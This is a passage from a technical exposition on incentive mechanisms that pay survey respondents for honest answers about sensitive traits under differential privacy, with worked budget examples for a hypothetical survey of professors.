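D = Pr(yes, yes) × Pr(no, no) − Pr(yes, no) × Pr(no, yes)

is zero. The average payment must be zero whenever D is, so D has to be a factor of the polynomial. But D can be negative, while the average payment cannot, because a respondent could always bring it up to zero by answering at random. The polynomial must therefore contain D², which already has degree four. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that questions with n possible answers require 2n questions, so a five-point scale would require ten.

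Aznag and colleagues also improve the four-question payments so that they vary less and do not depend on the order of the questions. In their version, two people receive nothing unless each says "yes" to exactly two questions. If both do, each receives 8/3 units when their answers match on all four questions or on none, and loses 4/3 units when they match on two.

If the number of questions can vary, an average of three or fewer is enough. In one scheme, the collector asks the person being paid and one other person two questions, and usually stops there. If both repeat their first answers on the second question, the collector continues until the person being paid gives her first answer again. Her payment grows with the number of extra questions, so Aznag and colleagues point out that she could raise it by continuing to avoid her first answer.

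None of this helps a collector with only one sensitive question, because asking about AIDS four times would produce the same answer four times. The collector would have to add questions about three other traits whose prevalence is equally uncertain beforehand, and each answer would be another fact to keep private. Under the determinant rule, a respondent also earns as much by reversing all four answers as by telling the truth, so even a slight reason to hide the truth could lead the respondent to reverse them.

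Rare conditions make the payments extreme. With the professors' prior for each of four diseases, the average payment for honesty is about 0.00002 units. To raise that to $2, a unit would have to be worth about $98,000, which a respondent would sometimes owe.

| | Peer prediction | Bayesian Truth Serum | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent reports | Her bit | Her bit and a prediction | Four yes-or-no answers |
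| Collector must know the prior | Yes | No | No |
| Other requirement | Shared prior | Shared prior | Questions equally uncertain beforehand |
| Smallest group | 3 people | Large, or 3 in a later version | 2 people |
| Suits one sensitive question | Yes | Yes, if the prediction is also protected | No |

For a single sensitive question, peer prediction therefore asks the least of respondents, provided that the collector has a good estimate of the prior.

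### What a payment reveals about the colleague

In the rare-disease example, a professor who reports "yes" and receives $78 can tell that her colleague reported having the disease. If she receives nothing, she can tell that he reported being healthy. Ghosh and colleagues call such payments inherently disclosive because they follow with certainty from one other person's reported bit.

Keeping the colleague's name secret doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one sick professor reports "yes" and everyone else, except perhaps Bob, reports "no". If Bob also reports "no", nobody can receive $78, because that payment requires two "yes" reports. If Bob reports "yes", the sick professor has a small chance of being paired with him and receiving $78. Bob's report therefore changes the probability of a $78 payment from zero to a positive number, which violates differential privacy for every finite ε. In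 a small department where people know a lot about one another, a single $78 payment might identify Bob.

The collector can instead score each report against all the others at once. The Brier score makes this easy, because a respondent's average score against many colleagues depends only on the share s of them who said "yes". In the example with the uniform prior, a "yes" pays 1 + 6s dollars and a "no" pays 7 − 6s. With 999 colleagues, a change in one colleague's answer moves her payment by only about 0.6 cents, and her expected payments are still $5 for honesty and $3 for lying.

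An exact payment would still reveal the exact share, so Ghosh and colleagues add noise to the total before they calculate the payments.

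## Running the private peer-prediction survey, step by step

In Ghosh and colleagues' survey, the collector publishes a noisy total as a share of the population and pays each respondent according to how well her report predicts that same total.

Suppose a collector wants to know what share of 10,000 professors have a certain condition. Nobody knows how common it is, so everyone starts from the uniform prior. A sick professor then expects two-thirds of her colleagues to be sick, and a healthy one expects one-third. The collector wants the estimate to be within 10 percentage points of the truth with at least 90 percent probability.

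### The procedure

Before the survey, the collector chooses the privacy level ε and announces the payment rule. The survey then runs as follows:

1. Each participant reports her bit to the collector in confidence.
2. The collector records a 0 for everyone who declines.
3. The collector adds up all n bits and adds one draw of Laplace noise, with scale 1/ε, to the total.
4. For each participant, the collector subtracts her own report from the noisy total and divides the remainder by n − 1. The result, m, is the measured share of ones among the other people.
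5. The collector pays each participant an amount that depends on her report and on m. People who declined receive nothing.
6. The collector divides the noisy total by n and publishes the result.

If the noise pushes a share below 0 or above 1, the collector uses 0 or 1 instead.

Suppose 4,130 professors report "yes" and the noise is −130. The noisy total is 4,000, so the collector publishes a share of 40 percent. The value of m is 3,999/9,999 for a professor who said "yes" and 4,000/9,999 for one who said "no", both about 40 percent.

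Recording a 0 for people who decline undercounts the sick if any of them declined. But a professor who declines then changes the total by at most one, just as she would by changing her answer, so the noise that hides her answer also hides whether she took part. Subtracting her own report in step 4 prevents her from influencing the figure that determines her pay.

The collector must draw the noise only once. If the collector drew new noise for each payment, someone who saw thousands of payments could average out the noise and calculate the total almost exactly.

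### Choosing ε and β

Dishonest answers and the noise can both make the published share wrong, so the collector has to divide the permitted error between them.

To limit the error from dishonest answers, the collector picks a small share α and looks for a threshold τ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least a share 1 − α of the population has a privacy cost coefficient c of τ or less. Here δ is the tolerated probability that the accuracy promise fails. If everyone up to the threshold answers honestly, the others can shift the result by at most α, even if they all lie in the same direction.

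The noise is larger than t/ε, in one direction or the other, with probability e^(−t). Setting t = ln(2/δ) makes this probability δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is therefore no more than

α + ln(2/δ)/(εn).

The paper prints ln(δ/2) instead of ln(2/δ). This is a sign error, because ln(δ/2) is negative and would imply that more noise makes the estimate more accurate. The paper also suggests ε = ln(1/δ)/(αn) for a total error of 2α, which leaves out the 2 inside the logarithm. In the example, following that suggestion would give a failure probability of up to 15 percent instead of 10 percent.

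The collector in the example sets α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, which leaves 5 percentage points for the noise. Since ln(20) is about 3, the noise term is 3/(10,000ε), which equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.006. The noise then has a scale of 167 people and stays within 500 people of zero with 95 percent probability.

The 10-point limit allows for 500 professors who all lie in the same direction, on top of unusually large noise. If everyone were honest, the error would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points.

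The remaining setting is β, the least an honest respondent should earn on average. The collector sets β = ετ, the most someone whose c equals τ can lose. With τ = $1,000, β is about $5.99.

The collector doesn't need to know how privacy costs are distributed, only a τ that is high enough. Each respondent, sick or healthy, must also believe that a randomly chosen colleague has a c of τ or less with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose 98 percent of healthy professors and 92 percent of sick ones have a c below $1,000. If half of all professors are sick, 95 percent of the population has a c below $1,000. But a sick professor expects two-thirds of her colleagues to be sick, so she puts the share at 94 percent, and the collector would need a higher τ. The main example in this section assumes that $1,000 is high enough both for the actual population and for what respondents believe about it.

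### The payment rule

The collector again turns each report into a forecast, but of m rather than of one colleague's report. A respondent who says "yes" receives the forecast p1, the average value of m that a sick person would expect if everyone were honest. A respondent who says "no" receives p0, the average that a healthy person would expect. In the example these are 2/3 and 1/3. (Replacing shares outside the range from 0 to 1 alters them by about 0.03 percentage points, which the figures below ignore.)

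If the collector scored a forecast q separately against each person in a group where a share m said "yes", the average Brier score would be

B(m, q) = 1 − 2(m − 2mq + q²).

Ghosh and colleagues shift and rescale this score. The payment is

ρ[B(m − h, q − h) − d],

where, with Δ = p1 − p0 as the posterior gap,

- h = (p0 + p1 − 1)/2,
- d = 1/2 − (3/2)Δ² + 2αΔ,
- ρ = β/(2Δ² − 4αΔ).

(The paper writes c for h, which has nothing to do with the privacy cost coefficient.)

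The shift h moves the two forecasts to equal distances on either side of one-half. For a rare disease, it turns forecasts of 9.5 and 4.8 percent into 52.4 and 47.6 percent. Without this shift, honest sick and honest healthy professors would expect different payments, and the collector would have to make sure the smaller payment was large enough. The deduction d lowers all payments until a lie earns zero or less on average, even if a share α of the other people misreport. The multiplier ρ then scales up the payments until honesty earns at least β.

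All this reduces to a much simpler rule. Let z be the midpoint between p0 and p1. After substitution, the payments are

- "yes": β/2 + β(m − z)/(Δ − 2α),
- "no": β/2 − β(m − z)/(Δ − 2α).

"Yes" pays more than "no" when the measured share is above the midpoint, and less when it is below. The two payments always add up to β, apart from a tiny difference from subtracting each person's own report.

In the example, h is 0, d is about 0.367 and ρ is about 38.5. A "yes" pays $25.68 × m − $9.84, and a "no" pays $15.83 − $25.68 × m.

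| Measured share among the others | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$9.84 | $15.83 |
| 20% | −$4.71 | $10.70 |
| 40% | $0.43 | $5.56 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 66.7% | $7.28 | −$1.28 |
| 80% | $10.70 | −$4.71 |

### Why honesty is the best choice

The main theorem is that, with these payments, there is an equilibrium in which everyone with a c below τ takes part and answers honestly. People with a higher c may decline, lie or tell the truth.

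To prove it, take a sick professor whose c is below τ, and suppose that everyone else below τ is honest. If all her colleagues were honest, she would expect m to be p1. She expects at most a share α of them to do something else, which can lower the average by at most α. So she expects m to be at least p1 − α.

The midpoint z is Δ/2 below p1, so she expects m to exceed z by at least Δ/2 − α. The payment rule divides this excess by Δ − 2α, which is twice Δ/2 − α, so she expects the result to be at least one-half. Because the payments change linearly with m, she needs to consider only its average. An honest "yes" earns her at least β/2 + β/2 = β on average, while a false "no" earns at most β/2 − β/2 = 0. For a healthy professor, the same argument works in reverse.

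She also has to consider her privacy, and there the proof assumes the worst case for honesty:

- If she answers honestly, she gains at least β from the payment and loses at most εc. Since β = ετ and c is below τ, she comes out ahead.
- If she lies, she gains nothing on average from the payment, and she may still lose some privacy.
- If she declines, she receives no payment. She may still lose some privacy, because the total then includes a 0 in her place.

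Honesty is therefore her best choice, and it leaves her no worse off than staying out, as individual rationality requires.

If 5 percent of the other professors misreport in the most harmful way, a sick professor expects m to be 61.7 percent. An honest answer then earns her $5.99 on average, which is exactly β, and a lie earns her nothing. If everyone else is honest, she expects m to be 66.7 percent, so an honest answer earns her $7.28 on average and a lie costs her $1.28.

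At $7.28 each, the expected total for 10,000 professors is about $72,800. The actual total depends on how many of them are sick. If half are sick, everyone receives about $3 and the survey costs about $30,000. If almost none or almost all are sick, it costs close to $158,000.

The proof works only if α is less than Δ/2. Otherwise the people who misreport could move the average past the midpoint, and a lie could be the better prediction. In the example the limit is 16.7 percent, and an α of 5 percent is well below it.

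The argument also assumes that, among professors with the same bit, those with a higher c don't hold different beliefs about their colleagues. Sick professors may still have higher privacy costs than healthy ones. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the assumption holds if each person's bit is drawn at random and her c is then drawn from a distribution that depends only on that bit. It would fail if, for example, some healthy professors had a high c because they worked in a department where they knew many colleagues were sick. Those professors would expect a high m and might earn more by saying "yes".

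Another assumption is that nobody benefits from misleading others about her health. Suppose a sick professor could gain up to εc from a false "no", because it makes others slightly more confident that she is healthy. The difference between honesty and lying could then be as much as 2εc, and the collector would have to double β to cover it.

Some professors may care about the published figure, perhaps because a high one would embarrass their university. Ghosh and colleagues show that the payments can offset this motive much as they offset a privacy cost. One professor's report changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If the best result is worth at most $1,000 more to her than the worst, her influence on the result is worth at most about $6 to her.

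Ghosh and colleagues also warn that the same payments may have other equilibria.

### What other people can see

The mechanism satisfies joint differential privacy, which Michael Kearns and colleagues introduced in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012).

For a respondent i, let M(b)₋ᵢ stand for everything that other people can see when the reports are b. This includes the published share and the payments to everyone except i. Let b′ be the same list of reports with a different entry for i. The mechanism is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every respondent i, every such pair of lists and every set S of things that others might see,

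Pr[M(b)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(b′)₋ᵢ ∈ S].

Even if the other 9,999 professors all compared their answers and payments, someone who was 50 percent certain of the last professor's answer could become at most 50.15 percent certain.

Adding Laplace noise makes the total ε-differentially private. The published share depends only on this noisy total, and each professor's payment depends only on the noisy total and her own report. So one professor's answer can affect the published share and the other professors' payments only through the noisy total, which is already private.

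Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, compare this kind of scheme to a billboard. The collector publicly posts a single noisy total, and each person combines it with her own data to work out what she will receive. The collector would therefore not need to tell the professors how much they had earned. The professors would still need a secure way to submit their answers, and the collector a secure way to pay them.

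The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the prior or on anyone's honesty. Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, emphasize this about their extension of the method. It holds in both cases because the noise is the same whatever people believe. If the collector gets the prior wrong, some respondents may earn more by lying, but their reports will be just as well protected.

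However, joint differential privacy does not protect a professor from someone who sees her payment. In the example with a published share of 40 percent, everyone who said "yes" receives 43 cents and everyone who said "no" receives $5.56. The payment rule is public, so a payroll clerk or anyone who sees her bank statement could work out her answer from the amount.

If ordinary differential privacy also covered a participant's own payment, she would have too little reward for honesty. At ε = 0.006, if payments are never negative and average $7.28 for an honest answer, lying can reduce her average payment by only about 4 cents. Honesty could cost her as much as $5.99 in lost privacy. For lying to reduce her average payment by that much, the survey would have to pay an average of about $1,000 per person, or $10 million in total.

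Hsu and colleagues faced a similar problem in assigning goods to buyers. If a good relates to treating a disease, giving it to the person who wants it reveals why she wanted it. Their method also limits what other people can learn about a buyer from the results they see, and relies on each buyer to keep her own result to herself.

### When honest respondents owe money

Ghosh and colleagues set out a model in which payments are never negative, but their formula can produce negative payments, as the table shows. A professor who honestly says "yes" owes the collector money if the measured share is below about 38 percent, and can owe up to $9.84. One who honestly says "no" owes money if the share is above about 62 percent.

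Under the uniform prior, an honest respondent has about a 15 percent chance of owing money. If the true share is 20 percent, about 2,000 sick professors owe around $4.71 each, while the healthy ones receive about $10.70. The theorem still holds, because it concerns average payments. But a collector would have trouble explaining why people who disclosed an illness should pay, and could hardly sue them without revealing their answers.

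Cancelling the debts, by paying zero whenever the formula gives a negative amount, weakens the incentive to be honest because liars owe money more often than honest people do. If everyone else is honest, a sick professor's average payment rises from $7.28 to about $7.76 if she tells the truth, and from −$1.28 to about $2.01 if she lies. Her gain from telling the truth instead of lying therefore falls from $8.56 to about $5.75. A professor with a c just under $1,000 might lose $5.99 in privacy by being honest and nothing by lying, so she could do better by lying.

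*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version of this problem. Most peer-prediction methods ensure only that honesty earns the highest average score. Honesty may not earn the highest average payment if the collector does anything other than multiply each score by a fixed amount and add a constant, such as paying a bonus for scores above a cutoff.

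Adding the same amount to every payment avoids this difficulty. With an extra $9.84 for each participant, nobody owes anything, and the difference between the payments for honesty and lying stays the same. In the example, the rule also becomes much easier to explain:

- A professor who says "yes" receives $25.68 times the measured share of "yes" among the others.
- A professor who says "no" receives $25.68 times the measured share of "no" among them, counting people who declined as "no".

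If the measured share of "yes" is 40 percent, these amounts are $10.27 and $15.41. An honest professor now expects about $17.12. This raises the expected total by about $98,000, from about $72,800 to about $171,000, without making the estimate more accurate.

The collector cannot recover this money by reducing β. The fixed amount gives people more than enough reason to take part but no reason to be honest. In the proof's worst case, honesty pays exactly β more than lying on average, so a smaller β would not outweigh the privacy loss of someone whose c is close to τ.

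The proof also assumes that respondents are risk-neutral, which could matter with a skewed prior. If a disease is probably rare, a healthy professor who says "no" will usually be paid well, but she would receive far less if the disease turned out to be common. If she is very cautious, she might say "yes" to avoid that small risk.

Paying in lottery tickets would also help here. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty then offers the best prospects to anyone who prefers a higher payment to a lower one, whatever her attitude to risk. A respondent must still weigh her better chance of the prize against her loss of privacy.

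In the example, the prize would be $25.68. A professor who said "yes" would win with probability m, and one who said "no" with probability 1 − m. If everyone else is honest, a professor wins two-thirds of the time by telling the truth and one-third of the time by lying. The expected total payment is again about $171,000.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a lottery adds luck to the payments, which makes a respondent's reward a less accurate measure of how informative her answers were. This is a serious drawback for a collector who wants to reward careful work, but it matters less here because a professor needs no special effort to report a diagnosis she already knows.

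The lottery also makes a leaked payment reveal less about a professor's answer. At a measured share of 40 percent, a professor who said "no" is 1.5 times as likely to win as one who said "yes", so a win is only weak evidence that she said "no". At 5 percent, she is 19 times as likely to win, and the payments would again need to stay secret.

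## Setting the budget for a chosen accuracy

The survey of 10,000 professors is expected to cost about $72,800 for an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth. Most of that money compensates people for lost privacy, so the total depends on ε. Halving the noise in the published share requires doubling ε, which doubles each professor's possible loss and the payment needed to outweigh it.

### The least privacy an accurate estimate can cost

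Ghosh and Roth proved a lower bound that applies to every differentially private way of estimating a count. Suppose the estimate must be within k people of the true count with probability at least 2/3, whatever the data. Then at least n − 4k people must each have an ε of at least 1/(4k). (Ghosh and Roth write k as αn/4, so at least a share 1 − α of people have an ε of at least 1/(αn). Their α describes the permitted error, not the share of respondents who don't answer honestly.)

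To prove it, suppose instead that more than 4k people have an ε below 1/(4k). More than 2k of them must have the same bit, say 0. Changing the bits of exactly 2k of these people to 1 raises the true count by 2k.

Before the change, the estimate was within k of the old count with probability at least 2/3. Changing several people's data can reduce a probability by a factor of at most e raised to the sum of their ε's, and here that sum is less than 2k × 1/(4k) = 1/2. After the change, the estimate is therefore within k of the old count with probability at least 2/3 × e^(−1/2), or about 0.40. Any such estimate is more than k away from the new count, so the mechanism is off by more than k with probability above 1/3 and is not accurate for all data.

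For 10-point accuracy among 10,000 professors, k is 1,000. At least 6,000 professors must then have an ε of at least 0.00025. If everyone's c is $1,000 and privacy costs are exactly c·ε, each of these 6,000 professors loses at least 25 cents. Individual rationality then requires the collector to pay at least $1,500 in total.

Asking only a random sample doesn't avoid the bound, because everyone who might have been in the sample has an ε above zero. A collector who asks a tenth of the professors needs ten times the ε within the sample to keep the noise the same in percentage points. Each professor has a one-in-ten chance of being asked, so her ε for the whole procedure stays about the same.

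The base example costs almost 50 times the $1,500 minimum, partly because its confidence level is 90 percent instead of two-thirds. At 90 percent, the proof would need the probability of an estimate near the old count to fall from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1. This requires an ε of at least ln(9)/2,000 for 6,000 people, which raises the minimum to about $6,600.

A simple mechanism costs more than that minimum. If all 10,000 professors were certain to answer honestly, Laplace noise with an ε of 0.0023 would change the count by at most 1,000 people with 90 percent probability. Compensating everyone for that loss of privacy would cost about $23,000.

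The remaining $50,000 or so is needed because the answers cannot be checked. Reserving half of the permitted error and failure probability for dishonest answers raises ε to 0.006 and the compensation to about $59,900. The last $13,000 makes the payments large enough that honesty remains each person's best choice even if 5 percent of the others misreport.

The minimum also assumes that the collector knows everyone's costs. If most professors had a c far below $1,000, a collector who knew this could pay them less, but the survey pays everyone enough for a c of $1,000.

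### Why a larger survey costs the same

Suppose the collector allows an error of α for dishonest answers and another α for noise, as in the base example. Then ε = ln(2/δ)/(αn), and β = ετ. If everyone is honest, the expected total is

nβ(Δ − α)/(Δ − 2α) = [τ ln(2/δ)/α] × (Δ − α)/(Δ − 2α).

The total payment doesn't depend on the population size n. With 100,000 professors instead of 10,000, each person's ε is a tenth as large and the average payment falls from $7.28 to 73 cents, so the total is still $72,800. Ghosh and Roth's minimum doesn't depend on n either, as long as the permitted error is a fixed share of the population.

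With τ still at $1,000, reducing the permitted error from 10 points to 5 raises the total to about $130,000. Keeping the error at 10 points but raising the confidence from 90 to 95 percent brings the total to about $90,000. The smallest error a collector with $20,000 could promise is 23 points, and finding more respondents would not reduce it.

The collector doesn't have to divide the error equally. Allowing 2 points for dishonest answers and 8 for noise reduces ε to about 0.0037, but τ must then cover 98 percent of professors instead of 95. The new division is cheaper as long as the higher τ is below about $1,800.

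Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, study a related problem in which the collector draws a random sample from a population and can rely on the answers. The collector must choose both ε and the number of participants N, because a small sample may be unrepresentative even without noise. Each participant receives (e^ε − 1)E, where E is the harm she expects even if she doesn't participate. For small ε this is close to εE, so E corresponds to c.

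In an example from Hsu and colleagues, an analyst has $30,000 to spend and wants to be within 5 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. About 20,000 participants at an ε of 0.0083 are enough if E is no more than about $182. They then consider smokers who fear a $1,274 increase in their insurance premiums. If there is a 20 percent chance that the insurer finds out anyway, E is about $255, and no combination of ε and N fits the budget, because compensation would be at least about $30,500 even with unlimited participants.

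This way of calculating E can help a collector estimate τ. A professor who would lose $500,000 if her illness became known, and who thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of that happening without the survey, has a c of about $1,000. If she thought the chance was 1 in 50, her c would be $10,000. A secret that is more likely to come out anyway therefore costs more to buy, because differential privacy limits the relative increase in a risk, and the same relative increase adds more to a large risk than to a small one.

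### One ε or many

Everyone gets the same ε, even though some people care much less about privacy than others, because setting a different ε for each person would require the collector to learn their privacy costs. Asking people for those costs would bring back the problem that the prices they ask can reveal their private bits.

The possible gain is also limited. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) compares two ways of estimating an average when the collector already knows the largest ε each person will accept. In the simple method, the collector picks one ε, discards the data of everyone who insists on a smaller one, and adds noise to the rest. In the personalized method, the collector keeps everyone's data but gives less weight to people who want more privacy.

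With two levels of privacy, the simple method has at most four times the mean squared error of the best weighted average, and so at most twice the typical error. If half of 10,000 people accept an ε of 0.006 and the other half accept 0.012, the typical error is about 2.4 points with the simple method and 1.7 with the best weighted average. Cyffers and Ziani prove that the gap can grow without limit with many levels, but they judge the gains from weighting modest in most practical cases. Their comparison assumes that people's data are unrelated to their privacy demands. In a survey about illness, discarding the most cautious people could bring back selection bias.

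Letting people choose their own ε can be worse than imposing one. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies people who pool data without payment because they all benefit from the estimate. When each person decides how much noise to add, people add too much, which makes the estimate less accurate. If a central designer sets the noise and people decide only whether to join, the result is within a constant factor of the best possible one under every model of privacy costs in the paper.

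### When the loss depends on what an observer learns

In the linear model, a professor's report can change the probability of a published result only slightly, but the harm from that result may be large. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the harm is also small if the result reveals little about her. When a result would have been almost equally likely whatever she reported, an observer hardly changes his mind about her.

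Ghosh and colleagues use a simple version of this model, in which the professor's loss from a result is at most c × ln(r). Here r is the result's probability under the report that makes it most likely, divided by its probability under the report that makes it least likely. Differential privacy keeps r at or below e^ε, so her loss from any result is at most c × ε.

That is the same ceiling as in the linear model, but she can avoid very little of the loss by lying. Observers see the result and not her report, so a given result does her the same harm whether she told the truth, lied or declined. Her choice matters only because it makes some results slightly more likely than others, and it can shift the probabilities by at most e^ε − 1. A result may also help her, by up to c·ε, if it makes her look healthier. The expected difference between honesty and any alternative is therefore at most

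2cε(e^ε − 1) ≤ 4cε² for ε ≤ 1.

Suppose an observer knows the other 9,999 answers and thinks the last professor is as likely to be sick as healthy. If the noisy total is higher than he expects from those answers, his estimate of the chance that she is sick rises to 50.15 percent. If it is lower, his estimate falls to 49.85 percent. If her c is $1,000, a high total might cost her $5.99 and a low one might benefit her by the same amount. Reporting "yes" instead of "no" makes a high total only 0.3 percentage points more likely, so honesty costs her about 4 cents on average, well within the general limit of 14 cents.

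The collector can accordingly set β to 4ε²τ, or 14 cents instead of $5.99. An honest professor now expects about 17 cents, and the whole survey costs about $1,740. With 100,000 professors, ε is a tenth as large and each payment a hundredth, so the total falls to about $174. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cost of protecting privacy approaches zero as the population grows. (For a very small survey this formula saves nothing, because 4ε² is less than ε only when ε is below 1/4. In the example, that takes more than 240 people.)

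### Choosing between the two models

The main advantage of the linear model is its generality. Its bound covers even the harm caused by an observer who misreads the published result, so the payments are high enough as long as τ is high enough.

However, the linear bound can greatly overstate what a person gains by lying. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election in which noise is added to the vote count and only the winner's name is published. If one candidate has two-thirds of the vote, a single voter has almost no chance of changing the winner. She gains almost nothing from voting honestly, so a privacy loss of c·ε could easily outweigh that gain. But her vote also has almost no effect on what observers see, so in the belief-based model her expected privacy loss from voting honestly is also tiny.

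Chen and colleagues discuss three objections to their own model:

- A small change in beliefs can have large consequences. An applicant who drops one place in a ranking may lose a job. They reply that she usually doesn't know where the cutoff is, so a small change in beliefs means only a small change in her chance of rejection. The reply is weaker if an insurer has a known cutoff and she knows she is close to it.
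- The model counts only what her own report adds to everyone else's. If an observer knows that all members of a department have the same condition or none do, the published share reveals her diagnosis even if she declines. The linear model leaves out this harm as well. It doesn't affect her incentive to be honest, since she cannot prevent it, but she receives no compensation for it.
- People may care about how they see themselves. A professor who finds it painful to write down her diagnosis has a cost that does not shrink with ε.

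The last objection is especially serious when payments are small. With 100,000 professors, the belief-based payments make honesty worth only about a fifth of a cent more than lying. Slight embarrassment, or the effort of thinking about the payment rule, could outweigh that.

The two ways of choosing the wrong model also have unequal consequences. A collector who uses the linear model when it isn't needed overspends by about $71,000 in the base example. A collector who sets β at 14 cents when losses are actually linear can count on honest answers only from professors whose c is below about $24.

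Neither total includes the cost of contacting people. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, and Hsu and colleagues also leave out payment for participants' time. If each contact costs $1, reaching 100,000 professors adds $100,000 to the $174 in payments. In the belief-based model, the combined cost is lowest at about 4,200 people, where contacts and payments each come to about $4,200. In the linear model, payments stay at $72,800, so every additional contact raises the total. If the respondents are a sample from a larger population, the collector also needs enough of them to keep the sampling error small.

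### When people already know the prevalence

The surveys so far assume a uniform prior, under which a professor can infer a lot about her colleagues' health from her own. Suppose instead that earlier research has led everyone to a Beta(10, 190) prior, with a mean of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The posterior gap Δ is then 1/201, or about 0.005. Since α must be less than half of Δ, or below 0.0025, the scheme can tolerate at most 24 dishonest respondents among 10,000.

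If α is 0.001, or 10 people, and the same error is allowed for noise, the estimate is within 0.2 points of the truth with 90 percent probability. But ε is then 0.30 and the average payment is about $400, so the survey costs about $4 million, even if τ stays at $1,000.

In practice τ would probably rise, because it now has to cover 99.9 percent of the population instead of 95 percent. If 5 percent of people have a c above $1,000, and the share above any amount is inversely proportional to that amount, then 0.1 percent have a c above $50,000. Setting τ to $50,000 would raise the total to about $200 million.

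Much of the $4 million pays for accuracy that the collector may not want. If α stays at 0.001 but 0.9 points are allowed for noise, the estimate is within 1 point of the truth and the total is about $445,000. With a uniform prior, the same settings would cost about $334,000, so the better-informed prior directly raises the cost by about a third. Its larger effect is to force α down, which makes a high τ hard to avoid.

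The actual bill also becomes very unpredictable, because with a small Δ the payments must change sharply with the measured share. In the $445,000 survey, a measured share of 4 percent would cost the collector about $1.4 million. At 6 percent, the professors would together owe the collector about $600,000.

### Putting the numbers together

All the cases below leave out contact costs and use a τ of $1,000, except the minimum, which uses a c of $1,000 for everyone.

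| Case | People | Permitted error | Confidence | ε | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and Roth's minimum | 10,000 | 10 points | 2/3 | 0.00025 for 6,000 people | $1,500 |
| Same minimum, higher confidence | 10,000 | 10 points | 90% | 0.0011 for 6,000 people | $6,600 |
| Linear costs, uniform prior | 10,000 | 10 points | 90% | 0.0060 | $72,800 |
| Linear costs, uniform prior | 100,000 | 10 points | 90% | 0.0006 | $72,800 |
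| Belief-based costs, uniform prior | 10,000 | 10 points | 90% | 0.0060 | $1,740 |
| Belief-based costs, uniform prior | 100,000 | 10 points | 90% | 0.0006 | $174 |
| Linear costs, Beta(10, 190) prior | 10,000 | 1 point | 90% | 0.033 | $445,000 |
| Linear costs, Beta(10, 190) prior | 10,000 | 0.2 points | 90% | 0.30 | $4 million |

A designer can avoid most dead ends by fixing the quantities in this order:

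1. Choose the permitted error and the failure probability δ. If existing research already gives the share to within that error, there is no need for a survey.
2. Estimate the prior and calculate Δ. This sets the upper limit on α, which is Δ/2.
3. Choose α and τ together, since a smaller α requires a higher τ. If no affordable τ covers a share 1 − α of the population, the scheme is unsuitable.
4. Choose the number of people n, and set ε to ln(2/δ) divided by n times the error that remains for noise.
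5. Choose a cost model and set β to ετ for linear costs or 4ε²τ for belief-based ones.
6. Calculate the expected total and add the contact costs. If the result is over budget, go back to the first step and accept a larger error.

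## What to do when respondents do not trust the collector

The budgets above depend on respondents giving the collector their true answers and trusting it to add the noise. If they don't trust the collector, they have no reason to rely on a promise of ε = 0.006. They can protect themselves by adding noise to their answers before handing them over, as Warner's respondents did with a spinner, and the collector then has to pay them to add less.

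Computer scientists call this arrangement local differential privacy and the trusted-collector version central differential privacy. *Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) describes the local version as one of the oldest formulations of privacy. In the local version, ε applies to each respondent's own report, so no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other. This limits what the collector learns about her. It also limits what everyone else learns, because anything the collector publishes depends only on the blurred reports.

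### A hidden fact and private opinions

Wang and colleagues study a collector who wants to know one yes-or-no fact about the world, called the state, rather than the share of people with some trait. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a new technology will succeed. Each employee has a private opinion that is correct with probability θ, which is between 0.5 and 1. Given the state, one employee's opinion reveals nothing further about another's. An employee who expects the technology to fail may not want her employer to know it.

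A respondent can decline to answer, or she can take part and choose how much to blur her answer. Her privacy cost is g(ε), which is zero at ε = 0, and each further unit of ε costs her at least as much as the one before. Everyone knows g, θ and the initial probability of each state. Payments cannot be negative, because survey organisers usually have no way to charge people. In the examples below, θ is 0.8 and an employee loses $1 per unit of ε, so g(ε) = ε.

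The collector sees a respondent's report but not how much noise she added to it, so it cannot pay her directly for using the privacy parameter ε it wants. It has to set the payments so that this ε is also the best choice for her.

### Why people blur both answers equally

Wang and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, an employee either uses symmetric randomised response or behaves in a way that is unrelated to her opinion. Under symmetric randomised response, she reports her true opinion with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), whichever opinion she holds. At ε = 1, that probability is 73 percent.

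The proof first rules out occasional refusals. If a respondent declined more often when she held one opinion, her refusals would be a clue to it. She could earn more, without losing any more privacy, by taking part more often when she held that opinion. If she declined equally often whichever opinion she held, she could earn more by always taking part.

Uneven blurring is also a mistake. Suppose she reports "yes" 90 percent of the time when she means "yes" and 40 percent of the time when she means "no". A "no" is then six times as likely when she means it, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.8. She would produce the same reports by using symmetric randomised response at that ε 70 percent of the time and saying "yes" regardless the other 30 percent. Her average payment is therefore a weighted average of what those two strategies earn. She should always use the symmetric strategy if it earns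 more, since the privacy loss is the same, and otherwise always say "yes" and lose no privacy.

Under symmetric blurring, everyone could also report the opposite of their opinion most of the time. The collector can then swap the labels, and the cost is the same.

### The least a blurred answer can cost

For an informative answer with privacy level ε, the average payment must be at least

V(ε) = g′(ε) · [(e^ε + 1)/e^ε] · [θ(e^ε + 1)/(2θ − 1) − 1],

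where g′(ε) is the rate at which her privacy cost rises with ε.

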